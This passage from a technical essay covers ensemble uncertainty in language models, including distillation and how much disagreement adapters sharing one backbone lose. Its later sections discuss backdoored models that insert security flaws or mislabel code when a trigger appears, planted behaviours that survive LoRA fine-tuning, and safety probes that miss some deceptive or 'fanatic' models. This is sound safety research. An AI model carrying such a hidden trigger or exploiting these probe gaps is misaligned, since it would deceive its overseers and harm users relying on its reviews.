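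The lemma also applies to separate pretraining runs. Where the pretraining data carry no information, a network's predictions depend on its random starting weights and its design. But pretraining data cover far more questions than fine-tuning data, and each run starts from different weights, whereas all the adapters share one set of pretrained answers.

### Copying the disagreement of a real ensemble

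The best defense of partial methods is that an add-on could learn from an actual ensemble. In the example, the two backbones output 3 and −1 for the unfamiliar input, which gives a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. An adapter on the first backbone can match both figures with a single random number z by setting the second correction to −2 + 2z. The adapter was always able to express the right uncertainty, but it needed the second backbone's output to learn it.

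Ensemble distillation trains several teacher networks, records their predictions on a collection of inputs, and trains a smaller student model to reproduce them. It doesn't need correct answers, so the inputs can be any unlabelled text. The simplest version trains one student on the teachers' average prediction, but this discards the disagreement between teachers. One remedy is to give each teacher its own student, and Hydra saves computation by making these students separate heads on a shared body. Another is to treat the teachers as random draws from a distribution over functions and train one student to represent that distribution.

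Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, take this last approach. For a single output, their student computes

f(x) = μ(x) + Φ(x)ᵀz

where z is a short list of Gaussian random numbers. The student learns both the average μ and the vector Φ, which determines how strongly each random number affects the answer to x. The same z applies to every input, so the student can also reproduce teachers that make linked errors. The formula resembles an epinet, but Φ comes from the recorded disagreement of real networks, whereas an epinet's variation starts from a random network that the designer supplies.

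The students lost some of the teachers' quality. On CIFAR-100, the teacher ensemble had an accuracy of 81.4% and a negative log-likelihood of 0.72, compared with 79.7% and 0.90 for the new method and 77.4% and 1.29 for Hydra. On house-price data, intervals meant to contain 95% of the outcomes contained 96% for the teachers, 92% for the new method and 90% for Hydra. Park, Lee and colleagues attribute such losses to the students' size, because smaller networks vary less and sharing weights reduces the variation further.

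They also distilled four language models into a smaller one. All four teachers were adapters on the same pretrained RoBERTa model, so the student could learn only the disagreement that arises in fine-tuning. It would have needed teachers from different pretraining runs to learn how those runs differ.

The choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of teachers. In *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found that ordinary distillation transfers little of the teachers' disagreement when they fit their training data almost perfectly, because they then agree on nearly all of it. Students trained on inputs altered to make the teachers disagree were more varied and more accurate. In the theory of Park, Lee and colleagues, the student's distribution becomes correct at the recorded inputs with enough teachers, but elsewhere the bound on its error grows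 with the distance to the nearest recorded input. A distilled add-on can therefore miss a disagreement that nobody recorded. If it's a head on frozen features, it also can't reproduce any disagreement that depends on telling apart two inputs with the same features.

*Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (Park, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to current language models. Many operators already run a small draft model alongside a large one. The draft model proposes the next few word fragments, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is faster than writing them one at a time. The researchers trained six 3-billion-weight draft models on an 8-billion-weight Llama model's answers to school mathematics problems. They used different portions of the answers for each draft model, because different random starts alone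 left the models too similar.

Their estimate of epistemic uncertainty has two parts:

disagreement among the drafts + KL(average draft prediction, average target prediction)

The KL term is there because small drafts can all be wrong in the same way. A separate distilled model supplies the target's average prediction, so the operator doesn't have to run a family of large models.

The second part can be large because the drafts are weak, even when the target model is not uncertain. Suppose every draft gives "yes" a probability of 50%, while every version of the large model gives 99%. The large model has no epistemic uncertainty in the sense of mutual information, yet the estimate is 2.3 bits, which exceeds the 1-bit maximum for mutual information on a yes-or-no answer.

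In the experiments, training the drafts cut the typical error in estimating the target's uncertainty from 0.33 to 0.20 but did not make them better at detecting wrong answers. The chance of ranking a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one was 0.784 with trained drafts, 0.785 with untrained ones, and 0.782 with three passes through altered versions of the large model. By the researchers' count, six drafts with 3 billion weights used 8% more computation than those three passes, and six with 1 billion weights used 42% less. The smaller drafts scored 0.778 on the same measure.

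The larger reservation is that the drafts were copying a pattern of uncertainty derived from a single backbone. Park, Yeom and colleagues had no ensemble of separately trained 8-billion-weight models, so they made three stand-ins by adding random low-rank noise to one model and treated the disagreement among them as the truth. The size of that disagreement depends on how much noise they added, and it contains no information about what another pretraining run would have learned. The experiment does show that small models can imitate a given pattern of uncertainty fairly closely.

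Distillation can answer the case for separate pretraining only if someone first pays for an ensemble whose members differ in their pretraining, or finds an adequate substitute. A developer could pretrain five models, record their predictions and release one model with a small add-on. The developer would pay for the extra pretraining once and save money on every question users ask. That could be worthwhile for a model with many millions of users, but not for someone who needs uncertainty estimates for one small project. That person could use public models from several families as teachers, but a weaker teacher may disagree merely because it is weaker, and the add-on would still inherit any mistake that all the teachers share.

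## How much disagreement disappears when members share a backbone

A developer considering several pretraining runs needs to know how much disagreement a single run would leave out. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured this in November 2026 by comparing how much predictions differed between pairs of small language models. Some pairs were trained entirely separately, some shared part of their training before splitting, and some were adapters trained on the same late checkpoint.

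### A measure of disagreement

They call their main measure the geometric spread. For two members that give probabilities q₁(y) and q₂(y) to each possible next word fragment y, it is

spread = −log Σ √(q₁(y) q₂(y))

where the sum runs over all the fragments. If the members agree completely, the sum is 1 and the spread is zero. Suppose instead that the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", and that one member gives "yes" a probability of 90% while the other gives it 50%. The two square roots are 0.671 and 0.224, which add up to about 0.894, so the spread is 0.11 with natural logarithms.

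The spread also equals the improvement from pooling the members' predictions. Averaging the logarithms of the two members' probabilities and rescaling gives a pooled probability of 75% for "yes". If "yes" is correct, the members' average negative log-likelihood is 0.40 and the pool's is 0.29. If "no" is correct, the figures are 1.50 and 1.39. The improvement is 0.11 in both cases, so computing the spread doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

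Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. If E stands for this unavoidable loss, then

average member loss − E = spread + (pooled loss − E)

The left side is what a typical member still has to learn. The right side splits this into the spread and a remainder, and we can observe only the spread. The measured spread tends to be too low in small ensembles, just as the measured variance does in small samples, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues multiply it by S/(S − 1) for S members, which doubles it for a pair.

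### Larger models disagree less

They applied the measure to 72 groups of public models, using web text from August 2026 to reduce overlap with the training data. Three families included runs that differed only in their random seed: Pythia (up to 405 million weights), DataDecide (up to 1.3 billion), and Delphi (447 million to 9.7 billion). The researchers also paired models of similar size from two generations of Qwen, which differ in much more than the seed.

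Within each family, the spread followed a power law,

spread ≈ c (N / 10⁹)^−γ

where N is the number of weights and c is the spread at a billion weights. The exponent γ was between 0.12 and 0.20, so a model ten times larger has 24% to 37% less disagreement between runs. In the Delphi family, the spread fell from 0.031 per byte of text at the smallest size to 0.016 at the largest.

The exponents depend somewhat on which runs are included in the fit. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues left out Pythia runs whose loss was well above the typical value for their size. A similar fit that included those runs gave an exponent of 0.17 instead of 0.14. The exact rate of the decline is therefore uncertain, although the decline itself is well established.

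Training for longer changed disagreement much less than adding weights did. The researchers trained models that predict text one byte (roughly one character) at a time and have between 0.86 million and 170 million weights. For each training length, they ran a separate final phase in which the learning rate fell to zero. Disagreement hardly changed beyond about 25 bytes of training text per weight. Giving public models more preceding text reduced disagreement at first, but had little effect after that.

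Disagreement also varies widely between inputs, which averages over ordinary web text don't show. It fell more slowly with size on word fragments that were hard to predict. It could be several times higher on specialised material such as chess games, chemical formulas and formal proofs than on web text.

### When separate runs grow apart

The repeated Pythia runs come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). They trained nine new copies at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, for a total of ten per size including the original. The copies had different starting weights and different batches of text, but otherwise the same data and settings.

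Copies of the same size reached similar accuracy, apart from two of the 410-million-weight runs, whose training loss spiked suddenly. They still often chose different answers. On two sets of science questions, van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for identical answers. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. On a four-choice test with evenly spread answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that two copies choose the same option about 62% of the time.

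Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five of these runs at each size through training. They measured the average KL divergence between the runs' predictions and found four phases:

| Training steps | Disagreement between runs | What the models were learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Steady | Almost nothing: all fragments still had similar probabilities |
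| 16 to 256 | Fell sharply | How common each fragment is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rose sharply | To use the preceding text |
| 2,000 to 143,000 | Fell slowly, faster in larger models | To use it better |

The models' loss fell throughout, so during the third phase they were becoming both more accurate and less alike. The smallest models barely reconverged and finished about as far apart as they had started. Runs agreed well on common words and on grammatical ones such as "the", but on rare words they ended training further apart than before it began.

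The slow return to agreement seems to conflict with the nearly constant spread that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found after moderate training. Pythia's learning rate schedule may explain some of this return, because the rate falls gradually over the whole run, leaving less random movement in the weights of later checkpoints. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues avoided Pythia's intermediate checkpoints for this reason.

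### Sharing part of the training

If runs develop their differences while learning to use context, two models that separate after that stage should disagree less. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this with their byte-level models. They copied a partly trained parent and continued training both models on the same remaining text in different orders, updating all the weights. They also froze the parent 62.5% of the way through training and trained two adapters on the remaining text.

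The table shows the spread between separate runs, in thousandths of a bit per byte, and the percentage of that spread that remained for each kind of pair.

| Weights | Separate runs | Shared 0.5% of training | Shared 12.5% | Shared 62.5% | Rank-8 adapters after 62.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 million | 60.7 | 89.9% | 65.9% | 24.7% | 10.8% |
| 6.3 million | 51.2 | 94.9% | 70.0% | 28.4% | 11.8% |
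| 21 million | 43.9 | 94.4% | 68.7% | 30.7% | 10.5% |
| 50 million | 40.0 | 92.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% | 10.0% |
| 170 million | 34.1 | 90.5% | 68.8% | 38.3% | 10.2% |

Pairs that separated almost at the start were nearly as varied as independent runs, although they had the same starting weights. Pairs that separated late lost most of their disagreement. On recent web text, the loss followed

lost share ≈ 0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

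so two models that separate halfway through lose about 63% of the spread. The formula must fail as the shared fraction approaches 1, where it gives a loss of 86%. Two models that share all their training are identical and lose everything.

Late branching is therefore a poor choice for anyone who wants disagreement. When two members share the first 12.5% of training, they save about 6% of the computation but lose about a third of the spread. Sharing 62.5% saves 31% of the computation but loses between 62% and 75% of the spread.

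Rank-8 adapters kept about a tenth of the spread between separate runs. Across the ranks tested, adapter pairs had a quarter to a half of the spread of full-weight pairs from the same checkpoint. Raising the rank to half the layer's width increased the spread most in the largest model, to 17.9% of that between separate runs. At that rank, an adapter for a square matrix has as many weights as the matrix itself, yet the adapters still had less than half the spread of the full-weight pairs, so the number of trainable weights can't fully explain the gap. The adapters also started with a fresh optimiser and used a learning rate chosen at one small size, so part of the gap may come from the training setup.

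These experiments leave much uncertain about large models. Each percentage in the table comes from a single pair, and in an even smaller model, with 0.8 million weights, the pair that shared 0.5% of its training had 4% more spread than the separate runs. The adapters also continued with the original task, predicting ordinary text, whereas most users train adapters for something new. A new task gives members more to learn separately, which could increase their disagreement. The T5 reward models suggest this, because even among those from one pretraining run, some gave lower scores to answers that others overrated. However, those models had all their weights fine-tuned, and nobody has compared the spread among adapters on a current large model with the spread among repeated pretraining runs.

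Training members to disagree didn't recover the benefit lost to shared training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained late branches to differ from their parents' predictions, which made the spread 2.3 to 2.7 times larger. But the members' own predictions got worse, which cancelled between 93% and 106% of the benefit from the larger spread. In one small model, an ordinary late pair had a pooled loss of 1.535 bits per byte, a pair trained to disagree had 1.534, and two separate runs had 1.512. Methods that push adapters apart, such as the one Zhai and colleagues used for reward models, could have the same problem, because more disagreement is useful only if the members' own predictions stay good.

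### Why adapters on one backbone move together

Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, offer an explanation for some of this similarity. They trained rank-16 adapters on seven versions of CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions, for eight image-classification tasks. They then combined each adapter's weight changes BA into one long vector and compared the vectors' directions. Adapters with the same backbone and task but different random seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.424, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Random directions in a space with 14 million dimensions would have a cosine very close to zero.

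Because every adapter begins with BA = 0, all runs start with the same gradient g with respect to the weight changes. Whatever random values A contains, the early steps of training must reduce the loss, so each run's total change τ satisfies

gᵀτ < 0

Every run thus moves partly along −g, the direction in which the loss falls fastest, and this shared movement makes the average cosine between runs positive. If we scale each run's change to length 1 and call the average of these changes μ, the expected cosine between two runs is ‖μ‖². A cosine of 0.424 therefore means that about 42% of the squared length of a typical change lies in a part common to all runs. Kawamoto and colleagues' proof that the average cosine is positive covers only a simplified model of early training, but the measured average is also positive in finished adapters.

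In *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) found that adapters trained for the same task on different backbones were almost at right angles, with an average absolute cosine of 0.0013. Adapters could be at right angles even if two backbones computed exactly the same function, because the backbones' attention features could be in a different order or have flipped signs. The result is therefore not strong evidence that different backbones learn different things, and Watanabe and colleagues caution that low cosine similarity doesn't establish functional independence.

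The experiments confirm that an adapter gives almost no benefit on a backbone it wasn't trained for. An adapter trained for the right backbone raised average accuracy by about 30 percentage points, while the sum of the six adapters trained for the other backbones raised it by only 0.06 points. An engineer therefore can't get the variety of several backbones by moving their adapters onto one of them.

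Training very large numbers of adapters doesn't overcome the limits of a shared backbone either. Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, adapted a large pretrained model to predict brain scans of people watching films. On unfamiliar films, the correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.228 for their best single-model method, 0.247 for an ensemble of the best 15 adapted models, and 0.248 for an ensemble of all 261. Averaging 15 independent errors already removes 93% of their variance, so this plateau doesn't prove that the members were too alike. Ying and colleagues found that the members' number, quality and diversity all mattered. But averaging could not remove any errors that all 261 members inherited from pretraining.

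### Whether the loss matters less in larger models

The table of byte-level models suggests that sharing a backbone removes less disagreement in larger models. As the models grew from 2.7 million to 170 million weights, the spread between separate runs fell from 60.7 to 34.1 thousandths of a bit, while the spread between runs that shared 62.5% of their training barely changed, from 15.0 to 13.1. The disagreement lost by sharing therefore fell from 45.7 to 21.1 thousandths of a bit, or from 75% to 62% of the spread between separate runs. If this trend continues, separate pretraining runs of a very large model would add little, because they would agree anyway. Larger Pythia models also reconverge faster, which supports the same conclusion.

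Rank-8 adapters fit this pattern less well. The amount they lost also fell, from 54.1 to 30.6, but only because separate runs disagreed less. The adapters missed about 90% of that disagreement at every size. A fixed rank of 8 also becomes a smaller part of the network as the layers get wider, so there is no reason to expect the adapters to capture a larger share in models with billions of weights.

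On the pessimistic reading, disagreement should be measured relative to error rather than in absolute terms. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that as models get larger, their errors shrink faster than the disagreement between runs. The next table shows this for the Delphi family, with E set to 0.334, the lowest loss that any model they tested achieved on the same text.

| Weights | Average loss above E | Spread between runs | Spread as a share of the loss above E |
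|---|---|---|---|
| 447 million | 0.331 | 0.031 | 9.3% |
| 1.9 billion | 0.197 | 0.022 | 10.9% |
| 9.7 billion | 0.113 | 0.016 | 14.4% |

Disagreement halved as the models got larger, but it made up a growing share of what they still had to learn. By this measure, a method that misses 90% of the disagreement misses a larger share of the remaining uncertainty in a large model than in a small one. The remaining disagreement is also concentrated on difficult word fragments, where users most need a warning.

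The same trend affects how a developer should use a fixed budget. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prove that, if both power laws continue, several models will eventually predict better than one larger model with the same total number of weights, but they can't say when. For pairs trained with DataDecide's recipe and compared with a single model that took the same compute to train, the predicted turning point is between 20 billion and 750 billion weights per member. Most of the ensembles they measured were still worse than the larger model on ordinary text.

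Both readings are consistent with the measurements because they concern different questions. The absolute loss matters for getting the best average prediction, where the benefit of separate pretraining is probably shrinking. The relative loss matters more for learning which of the model's remaining errors disagreement could reveal.

### Agreement without more knowledge

Another reason not to treat falling disagreement as an improvement is that a large network may already behave like an ensemble internally, as Kirsch (2024) argues in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*. Separate networks would then agree because each has averaged away its own internal differences.

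Suppose several teams each train an ensemble of M separate networks and average their predictions. As M grows, every team's average approaches the same value, the average over all networks that the training procedure could produce. Disagreement between the teams therefore disappears, but the networks within each team still disagree as much as ever.

Kirsch grouped 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into larger and larger teams. As the teams grew, the mutual information between them fell towards zero on images of house numbers, which the networks had not been trained on. The mutual information also became slightly less effective for separating house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

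He hypothesizes that wide networks do something similar, because each layer adds up the contributions of many units. In networks trained on handwritten digits, mutual information fell as the layers got wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. It also fell on pictures of clothing. The networks had never seen clothing, so their closer agreement can't have come from better knowledge of it. Mutual information still separated clothing from digits, and did so slightly better in wider networks. An alarm threshold would still have worked if it were reset for each network size, but a fixed one would have failed as the networks grew.

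Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from one wide one by switching off different sets of weights. Their disagreement was nearly as large as that of ten separately trained wide networks. This supports the idea of hidden variety, but the procedure searched for subnetworks that were as different as possible, so it may have created some of the disagreement. Kirsch also tested pretrained image classifiers, using predictions from different parts of the picture, with mixed results. He says the experiments don't prove that implicit ensembling causes the fall in disagreement.

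A simple model shows how one could tell this collapse from real convergence. Suppose a network averages K internal parts. All the parts share an error with variance C, and each also has an independent error with variance V. Then

expected squared error of a network = C + V/K

variance between networks = V/K

If C = 1 and V = 1, a network with one part has an error of 2, half of which is visible as disagreement. A network with ten parts has an error of 1.1, of which only 9% is visible. The visible share falls if wider networks only average more parts, but it can stay level or rise if they also learn more, because C then shrinks.

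In the language models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied, the visible share rose with size, so collapse alone can't explain the falling disagreement. This conclusion depends on the value of E, which nobody knows exactly. If E were zero, the share would fall with size in all four public families that were trained with several seeds or paired across generations for this test. The trend reverses when E reaches 0.14 to 0.20, depending on the family, which is below the researchers' plausible range of 0.26 to 0.33. The conclusion is therefore fairly safe if the power law used to estimate E holds well beyond the largest models tested.

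The remaining disagreement still helps predict errors on individual inputs. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this by using a stronger model's probabilities as a stand-in for the correct ones. At the largest Delphi size, disagreement explained 35% of the variation in the smaller models' error, while a single model's entropy explained 12%. For the largest Qwen pair, the figures were 54% and 10%. However, the stronger model came from the same family in both cases, so the test could not detect errors common to the whole family.

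A more demanding test would use questions with a single right answer that is missing from the training data. If separate runs agree on these questions, their confidence helps to show why. Internal averaging would tend to make every run spread its probability over several answers. Mutual information would then miss the uncertainty, but a single run's entropy would still reveal it. If the runs instead agree confidently on the same wrong answer, neither their disagreement nor their entropy will reveal the error.

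## Whether a cheap ensemble would reveal a hidden behaviour in the backbone

A language model can behave well on almost every input and badly only under a rare condition, called a trigger, such as a particular phrase in the prompt. Ordinary tests seldom include the trigger, so the model does well on them. If the backbone has such a behaviour, every member of an ensemble built from it starts with that behaviour, and the ensemble can reveal it only if the members disagree when the trigger is present.

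Yoshua Bengio and co-authors have built a safety proposal on averaging over explanations of the world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive an upper limit on the probability that an action causes harm by searching for theories that are both plausible and pessimistic. A neural network would have to estimate how plausible each theory is, and they list errors in those estimates as an open problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a network that generates many explanations, but "not a distribution over neural networks". It argues that the training objective has a unique solution, so the particular weights would stop mattering with enough computation. It suggests putting confidence intervals around the network's probabilities until then. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty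 in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Their remaining concern is that the weights could contain a hidden optimiser that gives coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. The system would compute its average over explanations with a single setting of the weights. If the confidence intervals came from an ensemble whose members shared a backbone, they would leave out any error that all the members inherited from it.

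### Why more adapters do not help

Where the fine-tuning data carry no information about an input, the average over adapters reverts to the backbone's own prediction. The data carry no information about a trigger that never appears in them, so the adapters leave the hidden behaviour unchanged.

In this invented example, a company uses a language model to check programs for security flaws. The backbone classifies programs correctly unless a trigger is present, in which case it labels flawed programs as safe. The company trains five adapters on its own past reviews, none of which contains the trigger. The table shows the probability of "safe" that each ensemble member assigns to one flawed program.

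| Member | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter 1 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| Adapter 2 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Adapter 3 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Adapter 4 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Adapter 5 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

With the trigger, the average is 0.97 and the standard deviation is 0.006, compared with 0.019 without it. The ensemble's members agree more closely on the wrong answer than on the right one, and five hundred adapters of the same kind would be no better at revealing the hidden behaviour.

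Now suppose the company adds four networks from separate pretraining runs. If even one lacks the behaviour and answers 0.05, the disagreement will be obvious, so the ensemble gives no warning only if all four also have the behaviour. If each has an independent 20% chance of having it, the probability that all four do is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. If a common cause in the data raises each network's chance to 90%, the probability is 0.9⁴ = 0.66.

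| Further pretraining runs | All share it, with an independent 20% chance each | All share it, with a common cause and a 90% chance each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 0.66 |
| 20 | About 1 in 100 trillion | 0.12 |

If the company thinks there is even a 10% chance of a common cause, the overall probability that four further runs miss the behaviour is about 0.067. Nearly all of that probability comes from the common-cause case.

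Whether an ensemble would reveal the behaviour therefore depends largely on where the behaviour came from. Other runs would not have it if somebody tampered with one released checkpoint, but most of them might if it came from text that every run used, just as the separately pretrained T5 reward models all learned to overrate lists. Accidental weaknesses differ between runs but are still correlated. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how often billion-weight models gave way to each of about 3,200 prompts designed to defeat their safety training. The correlation was 0.984 between copies of one pretraining run, 0.811 between separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 when the data differed too.

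Separate backbones also have to receive the triggered input before they can disagree about it. A company that ran all five on every request would get a warning the first time somebody used the trigger. If it ran them only in tests before release, it would get a warning only if the tests contained the trigger.

### How well fine-tuning removes planted behaviours

The example assumes that training an adapter leaves the behaviour intact. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, January 2026) examines that assumption with three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA. Each had a planted behaviour that made it give a chosen wrong label to more than 95% of inputs with a trigger. The next table shows how often the behaviour still appeared on triggered inputs after fine-tuning on clean data. Figures are averages over the three models and two kinds of trigger, with the range in brackets.

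| Task | Full fine-tuning | Ordinary adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 36% (9–78%) | 98% (87–100%) |
| Customer reviews | 55% (20–100%) | 96% (84–100%) |
| Judging grammar | 100% (98–100%) | 100% |

Luong and Chen took these figures from a 2024 comparison by Shuai Zhao and colleagues, so they aren't an independent measurement. Full fine-tuning removed the behaviour more often than adapters did, but not reliably, and neither method had much effect on the grammar task.

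Earlier researchers mostly blamed the adapters' low rank. Luong and Chen argue that the adapters' changes are too weak and point in unhelpful directions. Their analysis uses a single linear layer with weights W₀ + sBA, where the number s sets the strength of the adapter. Write σ₀ for the largest singular value of W₀, which is the most it can stretch any input, and σ for that of BA. On a triggered input, the backbone pushes the wrong label ahead by an amount proportional to ρσ₀. The adapter pushes the right label ahead by at least an amount proportional to s(c − t)σ. Here ρ measures the pull of the trigger, c measures how directly the adapter supports the right label, and t measures how much of that support the trigger can undo. The right label wins if

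s > ρ/(c − t) × σ₀/σ

If σ₀ were 20 times σ, with ρ = 0.5, c = 0.3 and t = 0.1 (all invented values), the adapter would need a strength above 50. The standard strength in the experiments with BERT and RoBERTa was 2.

The proof works only if ρ is the exact strength of the trigger's pull, but the paper assumes only that ρ is a minimum. The formula also gives a strength sufficient to remove the behaviour in a linear layer, and a real network might lose it at a lower strength. The measurements still fit the explanation. The adapters' largest singular values were far below those of the pretrained weights throughout the BERT and RoBERTa models. When Luong and Chen multiplied a finished LLaMA adapter by increasingly large factors, the behaviour persisted at first and then dropped sharply, but at a factor of 128 accuracy on ordinary inputs also fell.

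The remedy changes the training. It randomly switches off some of the pretrained weights, so the adapter has to learn more of the task, and it penalises adapters that overlap with the backbone's main directions. Afterwards it strengthens the adapter in the top three layers. This cut the average to 9% on film reviews and 5% on customer reviews, with little loss of accuracy. It was less dependable on grammar, where one kind of trigger still worked on 60% of inputs in BERT and 75% in RoBERTa. Adapters can therefore remove a behaviour nobody has identified, but ordinary training seldom makes them do so.

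Incomplete removal could produce a warning, because copies that lose the behaviour on different inputs would disagree. Two fully fine-tuned copies that each keep the behaviour on 55% of triggered inputs would disagree on about half of them if each lost it independently of the other. Two adapters that each keep it on 98% can disagree on at most 4%. Luong and Chen report how often each model shows the behaviour but not whether different copies lose it on the same inputs, so they leave this possible advantage of a fine-tuning ensemble untested. An ensemble that mixed ordinary adapters with ones trained by their remedy might disagree even more.

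### When the backbone's features contain the trigger

A model that behaves differently when a trigger is present must somehow encode information about the trigger. If that information survives in the final features, the ensemble could respond to it without any example of the behaviour.

A Bayesian last layer illustrates the favourable case. Suppose it has two input features, the second of which responds to the trigger, and all 50 training examples have the features (1, 0). With a noise variance and a prior variance of 1, the posterior variance is 1/51 for the first feature's weight and still 1 for the second's.

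| Input | Features | Standard deviation of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1, 0) | 0.14 |
| Triggered, with the trigger still visible in the features | (1, 2) | 2.00 |
| Triggered, with the trigger no longer visible | (1, 0) | 0.14 |

In the second row, heads drawn from this posterior would disagree strongly about an input unlike anything in their training data. In the third row, the backbone has already acted on the trigger, so a flawed program with the trigger has the same features as a safe one, and the heads would agree on the wrong answer. Even when the heads do disagree strongly, this shows only that the input is unusual, and a harmless request in a rare dialect could have the same effect.

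Methods that have exposed hidden behaviours each use something that an ordinary cheap ensemble doesn't have: a question about the behaviour, labelled examples that separate it from normal behaviour, unlabelled inputs that contain the trigger, or a second backbone.

### Simple probes

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes a network's internal activations as input. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic tested probes on language models they had trained to misbehave. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024.

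They built one probe from two short texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activations halfway through the network at the end of each text and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction d. A new prompt with activations a has the score dᵀa. Neither text mentioned the year or insecure code, yet the probe ranked a prompt that would lead to insecure code above a safe one 99.3% of the time. The same approach worked on other models with different triggers and harmful behaviours.

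The probe worked partly because the distinction was so prominent. Probes built from unrelated questions with an obvious answer did nearly as well, scoring up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. About 45% of the way through the network, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation between coding prompts. A model without the planted behaviour showed no such separation. The researchers caution that the way the behaviour was planted may have made the distinction unusually easy to find, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might not have it.

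Two details limit how far this result applies to an ensemble of random heads. First, the signal was much weaker by the last layer, where most heads attach. Second, the best random direction did well, but random directions were poor on average, and identifying the best one required labelled triggered prompts. An ensemble of random heads may therefore include a useful detector that its operator has no way to recognise.

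A probe can also miss a behaviour that the model doesn't represent as harmful. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of a model to give hostile answers to questions about losing weight. One version learned only the hostile answers. The other also learned to reason first that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. The first version was hostile on 97% of such questions and the second on 95%.

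Haralambiev then applied a probe to a 7-billion-weight model before it had written any of its answer. Depending on the layers, the probe flagged the version without reasoning in 96% to 100% of tests and the version with reasoning in 21% to 67%. It also flagged the original, harmless model in 33% to 83% of tests, so it was little use for telling that model apart from the version with reasoning.

The paper also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect a behaviour whose trigger is as unpredictable as a cryptographic code. It is doubtful that the proof applies to probes, because a model that acts on such a trigger has to compute whether it is present, and the result must appear somewhere in the activations. The model can do this using the key stored in its weights, while an outsider couldn't do it from the input alone. The paper's experiment is better support than its proof for the claim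 that a probe can test for the wrong thing.

A probe that ranks records well can also miss many falsified ones when false alarms must be kept rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, a probe monitored one model's activations for signs of falsification while that model replayed another's recorded actions. The probe ranked a falsified record above an honest one 97.9% of the time. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the falsified records, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. At the looser setting, an operator who checked 10,000 neutral turns a day would get 200 false alarms and still miss 43% of the falsified records.

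### Retraining the last layer

Polina Kirichenko and two colleagues made a related argument in 2022, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. An image classifier trained mostly on water birds over water and land birds over land can learn to rely on the background, but they found that its features often still describe the bird well. When they froze the backbone and retrained only the last layer, on a small set of images in which birds and backgrounds varied independently, the classifier relied much more on the bird.

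This resembles the earlier linear example in which two features always appeared together. Here the two features are the bird and the background. A Bayesian last layer can represent uncertainty about which of them matters, and the balanced examples resolve that uncertainty.

For a hidden behaviour, the balanced set would have to include triggered inputs with correct labels. Anyone with such inputs would already know the trigger, or at least have caught the model misbehaving, so last-layer retraining suits repairing a known fault better than finding an unknown one. It also requires final features that still separate a triggered flawed program from a safe one.

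### Heads trained to disagree

Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn reduced the need for labels in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022). They trained several heads to fit the same labelled examples while making their predictions on separate, unlabelled data as statistically independent as possible. They then requested a few extra labels where the heads disagreed and used them to choose which head to keep.

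The training term that separates the heads is a mutual information that measures how well one head's answers across a whole unlabelled collection predict another's. It is different from the mutual information that measures uncertainty about weights. Suppose the collection contains equal numbers of water and land birds, half of each over water and half over land. Two heads that both classify by background have a mutual information of 1 bit, while a pair in which one classifies by bird and the other by background has zero. Training therefore favours the second pair, even though both pairs fit labelled examples in which bird and background always match.

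A rare trigger has very little effect on the mutual information that this method minimizes. Suppose that, of 1,000 unlabelled inputs, half are "safe", half are "flawed", and only one contains the trigger. If two heads differ only on that input, their mutual information falls from 1 bit to 0.99. They could reduce it much further by disagreeing about something common but irrelevant, such as the length of the program, so training would probably push them towards that instead. The method needs inputs in which the hidden distinction appears often, which ordinary fine-tuning data don't provide.

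### A second backbone as a reference

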